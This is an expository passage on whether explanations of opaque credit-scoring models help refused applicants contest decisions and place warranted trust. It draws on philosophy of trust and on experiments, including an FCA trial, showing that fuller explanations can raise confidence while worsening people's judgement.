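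Checking each protected feature separately may not be enough to detect discrimination. A model could reject a Black woman, and also reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. If each feature has two values, three features produce seven combinations of changes to check, and six produce 63. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to send can leave out the damaging ones.

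Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose which questions to put to the model. Each person could ask a limited number, with help from a caseworker and a summary of the features that matter most on average. Ana could ask what her score would be without the missed payment. If the payment was not hers, the answer and proof of the error would be enough to overturn the refusal.

Queries have to be limited because people could otherwise use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information. Ana could map her simplified model with seven queries. A model with 15 features that take five values each has about 30 billion combinations, so ten answers would reveal little. But thousands of applicants could pool their answers, and a competitor could build a useful imitation without testing every combination. A low limit reduces these risks but also makes it less likely that an applicant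 will ask the right question. Barocas and colleagues note that Credit Karma already offers a credit score simulator, so some businesses can accept limited exploration.

Gaming is a smaller danger when people use queries to contest a decision than to plan their next application. Even so, questions about utilisation could show Ana how much debt to hide before applying again. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are better able to exploit such knowledge, which could increase inequality. A lender could reduce this risk by restricting queries to facts the applicant disputes.

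Caseworkers would probably be the largest expense. If 2% of 100,000 applicants refused each year each needed an hour of a caseworker's time, at $100 an hour, the lender would pay $200,000 a year. It would pay to train a few hundred comparison models once per version of its model, not once per applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals could burden lenders and expose proprietary information, but they reply that if a lender cannot support people who want to contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether the lender should automate those decisions. They also argue that the GDPR's right to contest may already entitle people to this evidence.

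These proposals work best when the lender wants to make correct decisions by its own standards. If a lender refuses Ana so that it can sell her a more expensive loan, better evidence that she will repay would not change its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence and mediate in such conflicts. Ana would need a regulator or a court that could examine the lender's policy and order the lender to change it.

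## What it takes to trust an opaque system

Contesting a refusal takes time and evidence, and Ana may have neither. She must then decide whether to believe the lender treated her properly. According to the argument for XAI, an explanation would help her trust or distrust the lender with good reason. Whether an explanation can do this depends on what trust is and on what she would be trusting the lender or its model to do.

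### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust differs from mere reliance because trust can be betrayed. An alarm clock that fails may disappoint its owner, but it does not betray her. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, but they disagree about what that factor is. Baier thought it was the other party's goodwill, and Russell Hardin thought it was that party's own interest in keeping the relationship going. Katherine Hawley argued that it was a commitment, whatever the motive for keeping it.

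A lender that invites applications commits itself to using accurate records and obeying the law. Ana has no reason to think the lender wishes her well, but on Hawley's account she can trust it to do those things even if it does them only to avoid fines.

Trust is an attitude, and it does not always match the trustworthiness of whoever or whatever receives it. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents mistrusted the measles vaccine because they wrongly thought it more dangerous than the disease. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2009) uses both examples to argue that people should aim to place trust well, not simply to trust more. She therefore sees little practical use in polls such as one from 2007, in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Such polls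 measure attitudes to whole professions, but a patient needs evidence of one doctor's honesty, competence and reliability in a specific matter. That evidence is hard to get because people who are untrustworthy have to hide it.

Ana also has to judge the model separately from the organisation using it. The two lenders that refused her used the same model and threshold, but one was trying to sell her a more expensive loan. She would be wrong to trust that lender's choice of threshold, though she could rely equally on both lenders' estimates of her chance of repayment.

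### Trust that depends on how good the system is

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in an AI system as trust in a contract. A person trusts a model if they believe it can meet a standard of behaviour and accept the risk that it will not. The standard might be accuracy, privacy or equal treatment, and Jacovi and colleagues insist on stating which one applies.

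Suppose Ana's lender promises that about 62% of applicants who score 0.62 will repay. With the model that scored short histories too low, this promise holds on average, but a promise that the score means the same thing for applicants with short and long histories would be false.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring how much people trust the model, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If their trust stays the same, it came from something else, such as an attractive interface. An applicant who trusts a sound model because the lender has an elegant app will not be harmed, but she would have trusted a bad model just as much. Similarly, distrust is warranted only if the system's failings cause it.

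The letter listing Ana's utilisation, short history and missed payment passes this test for only some promises. If the lender switched to a model that ignored missed payments, an accurate letter would change, and her trust could change with it. But an honest lender and one selling expensive loans would send identical letters, so if the letter persuades Ana that the threshold is fair, her trust is unwarranted even if her lender is honest.

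Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways in which people's trust in a model can be warranted. *Intrinsic* trust comes from following the model's reasoning and finding that it matches their own idea of sound reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respected studies. *Extrinsic* trust comes from seeing the model perform well, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the evaluation, so the test cases must resemble the cases in which people will rely on the model.

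### The argument from opacity to distrust

Some philosophers think that opacity makes good trust impossible. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To trust something with good reason, people need reasons to believe that it is competent and will act properly.
2. To have such reasons, they must understand how it reaches its results.
3. People cannot understand how an opaque system reaches its results.
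4. Therefore, they cannot trust an opaque system with good reason.

An example in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) supports the second premise. A client committed to fighting climate change gives a broker money to invest. The broker knows about her commitment but buys into fossil fuel companies and earns a good return. The client may still feel betrayed, because she cared how the broker made the money as well as how much.

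The first premise has exceptions. Parents may lend a teenager the car without much evidence that he will drive carefully, hoping that their trust will make him more responsible. Ana's trust is unlikely to make a lender more responsible, so she needs evidence.

The second premise is much weaker, because patients trust doctors whose knowledge they do not share, and passengers board aircraft whose engines they cannot explain. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, adds that people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. Wood imagines an opaque military system that works as intended in every test and always holds back when a target is unclear. Its operators could reasonably judge it capable, reliable and even, in a loose sense, ethical.

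Baron's *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025) accepts that some kinds of trust may require explanations but argues that those kinds are not appropriate for AI. On Baron's view, people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have good enough evidence from past cases (a sound inductive basis). Ning Fan replied that opacity disqualifies these systems from trust. Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025) finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

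Past cases are good evidence for what the researchers Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman call performance trust, the expectation that something is capable and reliable. Computational reliabilism is a theory of when that expectation is justified. The broker's client had a different complaint because she also expected sincerity and ethical conduct, which Malle and Ullman call moral trust. Yet even she needed only a list of the investments, not an understanding of how the broker thought.

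Scientists depend on colleagues' results that they cannot check themselves, and many philosophers think this takes trust and not mere reliance. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, argues that it is unclear how these relationships can accommodate an application whose workings no human can fully grasp. A scientist who asks a colleague to defend a result may learn only that the system passed its tests. That may be enough for a prediction of repayment, since a lender can count how many borrowers default.

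The third premise treats understanding as all or nothing. Ana cannot take in hundreds of trees, but she could learn which data the lender used and what would have happened if her utilisation had been low. Understanding also helps less than the argument requires. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a layperson who doesn't know what sound reasoning about the subject looks like will not have intrinsic trust in even a simple decision tree. An applicant could read every line of the old scorecard that gave more points for two months at an address than for two years, and still not know whether to trust it.

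### What supports trust in doctors and aircraft

Patients and passengers have other grounds for trust, but few of these are available to someone in Ana's position.

| Ground for trust | Doctors and aircraft | A lender's model, as Ana sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Patients often see whether they recover, and crashes make the news | The lender knows how approved borrowers repaid, but not how refused applicants would have |
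| Accountability | A doctor can lose the licence to practise | Regulators can punish discrimination, but a wrongly refused applicant may never find out |
| Independent checks | Authorities license doctors and certify aircraft | A supervisor may examine the model, mainly to protect the bank |
| Shared interests | The pilot is on the plane | A default costs the lender much more than a wrongful refusal |
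| Familiarity | A patient may know a doctor for years | She sees one decision |

Wood emphasizes familiarity. Dog owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why dogs behave as they do. Pilots and tank commanders can sense that something is wrong with a machine before they can say what. A loan officer who has seen thousands of scores might develop a similar sense for the lender's model, but an applicant has no opportunity to develop one.

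All these grounds can mislead people, so trust can be reasonable on the available evidence even when the person trusted does not deserve it. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) recount the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients probably had ordinary grounds for believing that she was competent.

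A lender could give applicants better evidence by testing its model and publishing the results. O'Neill argues that audits and similar checks should give organisations a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use, but many do neither. Patients sign consent forms they cannot understand, which protects doctors from liability but gives patients little evidence about whether to trust those doctors. School league tables are easy to read, but they achieve this by assuming that exam marks in all subjects are equivalent.

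A lender's 300-page validation report would have the same fault as the consent forms, and a single accuracy figure could mislead people as a league table does. The lender could publish something more useful, such as, "As a test, we approved 400 applicants with short credit histories who scored just below our threshold, and 79% of them repaid." Anyone who knew that the lender breaks even at a 74% repayment rate could see, without knowing anything about decision trees, that it was refusing people it should approve.

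### Whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it

Test results can show that a model is reliable, but some philosophers, including Ryan and Hatherley, argue that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Durán and Pozzi trace this view to theories on which trust involves counting on someone's goodwill or holding them to an obligation. On these theories, people cannot trust software because it has no goodwill and cannot take the blame. Critics also warn that talk of trusting AI may let designers shift responsibility for harm onto their products.

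Other philosophers think trust in AI is possible. Nickel argues that people trust a system when they give it discretion over a decision, and that its designers bear the obligations that come with that trust. Sutrop thinks that trust in AI is really trust in the people who make it. On all these views, Ana would hold people responsible for a bad decision, so the views differ less in practice than in theory. The model might rate her too low, but only the lender could apologise, correct the decision or stop using the model.

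Von Eschenbach answers the black box problem by looking for trust in the *socio-technical system*, meaning the technology together with the people and institutions that build, run and oversee it. A cancer patient does not have to understand a diagnostic network. She trusts her doctor, who trusts a technician, who presumably can interpret what XAI reveals about the network. Companies and institutions that use opaque AI should therefore make themselves trustworthy through ethical audits as well as greater transparency.

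This works well in medicine because, as von Eschenbach observes, everyone involved shares the aim of treating disease. Ana's and her lender's aims overlap less, since she wants a loan she can afford and the lender wants one that makes money. The loan officer, who would have to take the doctor's role, may also know little more about the model than Ana does.

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, gives explanations a larger role. Like Kim and Routledge, who based a right to explanation on trust, Cheon thinks that decision-subjects need explanations for their trust to be warranted. Decision-makers also need them to decide when to overrule an algorithm. Other duties can outweigh the duty to provide explanations, for example when an opaque system diagnoses a serious illness more accurately.

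Cheon borrows the philosopher Karen Jones's idea that trustworthiness requires both competence and responsiveness. Responsiveness means treating the fact that someone is counting on you as a reason to act. A pill can be competent, but only the people and institutions behind it can be responsive. If they have shown that the pill is safe and effective, and patients know when to take it, nobody needs to explain how it works. Cheon thinks algorithms that judge people are different, because people expect the process itself to be fair and cannot check it when it is hidden from them.

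Robbins objected that explanations do not help applicants, because someone who learns that a lender refused her over a high debt-to-income ratio still cannot tell whether that ratio justifies a refusal. Cheon replies that explanations may be necessary for judging a decision even if they are not sufficient.

It is hard to show that explanations are always necessary. Researchers found the racial bias in the US algorithm for selecting patients without having to explain individual scores. Cheon's argument is stronger for individual cases, such as a missed payment recorded by mistake, but even then a list of the data used might be enough.

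### When distrust is justified

On Hawley's account, Ana distrusts a lender if she believes it has a commitment but will not rely on it to keep that commitment. She can lack trust in the lender without distrusting it, for example if she has no opinion of it or avoids it only because another is cheaper. The customer in the Vienna case had grounds for distrust, because Dun & Bradstreet Austria added nothing to its answer even after a final court ruling against it.

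A decision-subject may also have less reason than the deployer to trust the same model. Jacovi and colleagues note that a loan officer risks a borrower defaulting, while an applicant risks a refusal or an interest rate she does not deserve. Suppose a lender tests two models on 1,000 people, of whom 800 would repay. The lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $285 on each default.

| | Model A | Model B |
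|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 740 | 710 |
| Refused, would repay | 60 | 90 |
| Approved, would default | 40 | 10 |
| Refused, would default | 160 | 190 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Lender's profit | $62,600 | $68,150 |

The models are equally accurate, but Model B earns the lender $5,550 more and wrongly refuses 50% more people. A developer's claim that Model B is 90% accurate is a good reason for the lender to rely on it, but a poor reason for Ana to do so.

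The developer also has more reason to protect the lender's interests than Ana's. If a model approves too many people who default, the lender can buy from another developer, so on Hardin's account the lender has some grounds for trusting the developer. Ana did not choose the developer and cannot take her business elsewhere.

Even a lender that wants to keep Ana as a customer might protect only the interests she would notice it neglecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection to Hardin with the example of an employer who treats women well only because he enjoys fantasising about them. Similarly, a lender might answer Ana's calls promptly and correct her file without complaint, but set its threshold to steer her towards a more expensive loan.

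Explanations from the lender have the same weakness. Durán and Pozzi point out that a method for explaining credit decisions could produce reports that favour the bank, and that checking it with a second method raises the same doubt about the second. The lender's own staff have less reason to worry, because they can choose the method and their employer loses money if the method hides a costly fault. Ana would be safer with an explanation that someone independent of the lender had checked.

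People from groups that lenders have mistreated may have further grounds for distrust. The philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy, drawing on the writings of Martin Luther King Jr., defines distrust as a confident belief that others will not act justly, and values it because it can move people to resist tyranny. An applicant who knows how other lenders treated her community may reasonably distrust a new lender even if its model is fair. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, her distrust is unwarranted because no failing of that model caused it. But the lender can hardly blame her if it has given her no evidence that distinguishes it from the others, such as error rates for each group, checked by an outsider.

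Outside checks can also reduce how much trust Ana needs. The more closely people monitor someone, the less they are trusting that person. If a regulator regularly tested the lender's refusals and published how many were mistaken, Ana could rely on the lender without trusting it, though she would have to trust the regulator instead. She would have more reason to trust a regulator whose job was to protect applicants than one whose main concern was the lender's solvency.

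## What explanations do to people's trust and judgement

In many experiments on explanations, researchers measure how much people say they trust a system or how often they accept its output. An explanation could increase both even if the system was bad. To find out whether trust is warranted, researchers have to check whether people accept the output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

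### How to measure good judgement

In a common design, a person makes a decision alone, sees an AI's advice and then makes a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible results when one of the two is right and the other wrong:

| | Person keeps their answer | Person switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
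| Person wrong, AI right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

If the person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. Two ratios summarise the other cases:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 files with a model's help. On 20 files the officer is initially wrong and the model is right, and the officer switches to the model's answer on 15 of them, a relative AI reliance of 0.75. On 10 other files the officer is initially right and the model is wrong, and the officer keeps the right answer on 4 of them, a relative self-reliance of 0.4. If explanations make the advice more persuasive, the officer might switch on 18 of the 20 but keep the right answer on only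 2 of the 10. The officer would then get one more file right overall but resist bad advice half as often. The explanations would look like a success in a study that measured only trust or overall accuracy.

### The FCA's trial of credit explanations

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. The researchers asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine themselves in Ana's position, as applicants for credit. Participants saw five applications, each with the applicant's details, the decision and an explanation, and chose whether to accept or challenge each decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for correct answers.

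The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation:

- **Data overview:** all the data available to the algorithm, including items it did not use, with their sources and the averages for past applicants.
- **Features:** only the items the algorithm used, how important each was, and whether it made approval more or less likely.
- **Combination:** the features explanation plus the sources and averages.
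- **Combination and rule:** all of that plus the exact rule, in a form such as "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

The algorithm was a small decision tree the researchers had built from real credit files to predict missed payments. It made one correct approval, one correct refusal and three incorrect refusals. One of the incorrect refusals relied on a debt collection account that the applicant had never had. Another relied only on debt collection accounts and ignored the applicant's £180,000 income and 11% credit utilisation. The third ignored relevant facts such as an income of £280,000.

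The table gives the share of participants who judged each decision correctly with the data overview, and the change in percentage points with the other explanations.

| | Data overview | Features | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
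| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were worse at judging its decisions but felt more confident. They had understood part of what they read. With the data overview, 67% could identify the most important feature, and the other explanations raised this share by 16 to 18 percentage points.

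The damage was limited to the two refusals where the algorithm's logic was at fault. Participants accepted the correct refusal about equally often with every explanation, so the fuller explanations prevented justified challenges without preventing needless ones. For the refusal based on wrong data, the features and combination explanations helped slightly, but adding the rule removed the benefit.

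Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons for this pattern. Simple errors may be easier to spot when there is less to read, and the data overview contained the most items. An account of the algorithm's logic may also lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule is any good. Adding the rule to an otherwise identical explanation reduced the share of participants who caught the refusal based on one feature from 71% to 59%, which supports the second idea. But the researchers did not design the trial to test either idea.

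Ana could make the same mistake if her lender's model had learned to penalize short credit histories too heavily. A letter explaining how the model treats them would prompt her to check whether hers is short. Since it is, she might accept the refusal without questioning the rule.

The trial has several limits. Participants judged invented applicants, whereas Ana knows her own finances and has much more at stake. Every group received some explanation, so the results do not show that people would do better with none. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if it differed from their own prediction of missed payments, which a real lender might dispute. The features explanations left out the items that the algorithm had ignored. Participants could still see those items in the applicant's profile, but the data overview made them more prominent.

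### Over-reliance on explained advice

An earlier set of experiments, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021), found a similar problem. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see how the model weighed each feature, while others saw only its prediction. Seeing these weights helped participants anticipate the model's predictions when it used few features. But participants who saw the weights were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes about unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Belton and colleagues cite this as evidence that extra information can hide errors.

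Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that when people worked with an AI about as accurate as they were, explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not they were correct. The clinicians who saw heatmaps from biased models had similar trouble rejecting wrong advice.

### What the meta-analyses found

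Atf and Lewis (2025), in the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. Differences in explainability therefore account for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared). The results also varied widely between studies. Even a strong correlation would not show that people's trust was warranted.

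In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of 27 articles, Haag (2026) examined whether people made more accurate decisions when choosing between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan. Haag reports standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

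| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, people with an explained AI would score about 5 points higher than people working alone, but less than 1 of those points would come from the explanations. When Haag excluded the studies with a high risk of bias, the estimated effect of explanations fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant, so it is unclear from the remaining studies whether explanations help at all.

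The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation has to suit the task. People in these studies were classifying cases, so the result for counterfactuals is weak evidence of whether they would help Ana plan her next application. The averages also combine results for good and bad advice, so they could hide a change like the loan officer's, in which people gain from good advice but resist bad advice less often.

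### Trust in AI-assisted court rulings

Explanations had a much larger effect on trust in a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a press release about the research, 859 UK adults imagined receiving an unfavourable court decision that a court had made with AI assistance. One group learned how the AI worked (a process explanation), another learned how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third received no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales:

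| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process) or 4.33 (outcome) |

The underlying paper is probably *Explanation matters*, which the law professor Brian Barry presented at a workshop in 2025. Trinity College Dublin's page *Professor Brian Barry* lists it among his publications.

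The explanations moved people from distrust to roughly the middle of the scale, and on average people were still more inclined to appeal than not. People may also act differently after a real ruling than they say they would after an imaginary one, because a real appeal takes time and money.

The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making the procedure seem fair. Feeling respected was the strongest factor, accounting for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This fits Tom Tyler's research on procedural justice, the fairness of how an authority makes decisions. As Abiri summarises it, an explanation people can understand signals that the authority is neutral, listens to them and respects them.

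Other experiments connect explanations with perceived fairness, though not always strongly. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people consider an AI judge less fair than a human one, but that a hearing and a more interpretable decision narrow the gap. Belton and colleagues cite an experiment by Binns and colleagues (2018) in which the kind of decision affected people's sense of justice more than the style of explanation did. They also cite a smaller experiment by Dodge and colleagues, with 160 participants, in which the type of explanation affected how fair people thought a decision was.

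If people trust an explanation because it makes them feel respected, an uninformative one might earn just as much trust. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband and colleagues, 2019), a small study of a nutrition app, found that explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. Abiri raises a related concern about online platforms that imitate courts by writing formal rules and offering appeals. These procedures can make a platform's use of its power less arbitrary, but they do not justify that power.

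### What fewer appeals could mean

Whether a fall in appeals is good depends on whether people have stopped contesting correct rulings or wrong ones. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and an appeal succeeds if and only if the ruling was wrong.

| | Appeals against correct rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | Wrong rulings left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 | 50 | 50 |
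| Explanation that helps people recognise errors | 330 | 70 | 30 |
| Explanation that only reassures people | 360 | 40 | 60 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals from 500 to 400, but one leads to 20 more corrections of wrong rulings and the other leads to 10 fewer. The Dublin study measured people's overall intention to appeal, so it cannot show which of these would happen. A court could get a better idea by comparing the number of successful appeals before and after it introduced explanations, although this comparison would mislead if the same explanation also persuaded the appeal judges.

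The FCA's results look more like mere reassurance. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, and 50 of the refusals are wrong because they ignore relevant facts. If applicants behaved like the trial's participants, about 26 would challenge wrong refusals when shown the data overview, but only about 16 when shown the fullest explanation. About 60 would challenge correct refusals in either case.

Low appeal rates are therefore poor evidence that decisions are right. US patients, for example, rarely appealed when insurers stopped paying for their care, but that didn't show the insurers were right. Abiri recommends impartial reviews with published timelines, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result. A lender could also have an independent reviewer check a random sample of refusals that nobody challenged. This would find some of the errors that applicants missed, even when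 their refusal letters were reassuring.

### Designs that improve judgement

Making people think before they see an AI's answer can reduce their over-reliance on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 participants who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. In some versions, people had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's advice, or click to request it. These versions reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. People who already enjoyed demanding thought benefited most.

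Explanations can also help if they make an AI's advice easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Solving a large maze takes effort, but if the AI highlights its route, a person can quickly see whether the route goes through a wall. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze, and had little effect when checking remained hard.

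Ana can check a list of her recorded payments against her bank statements. To check a rule about short histories, she would need the lender to publish how often applicants with short histories repaid when it approved them as a test.

The order may matter too. The lender could first ask Ana whether her data are correct and whether anything important is missing, and only then explain how the model used them. This would give her a chance to mention her savings before the lender's rule narrowed her attention. The experiments in which people formed a judgement first make this approach promising, but they did not test it on refused applicants.

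Belton and colleagues point out that the FCA's Consumer Duty requires UK firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications help customers make good decisions. A lender could show volunteers different letters, include some decisions with known errors, and count how many errors they caught. It would learn much less by asking whether the letters were helpful. In the FCA trial, more than 90% of participants in every group said the information was helpful, including the group in which about 69% accepted a refusal that had ignored relevant facts.
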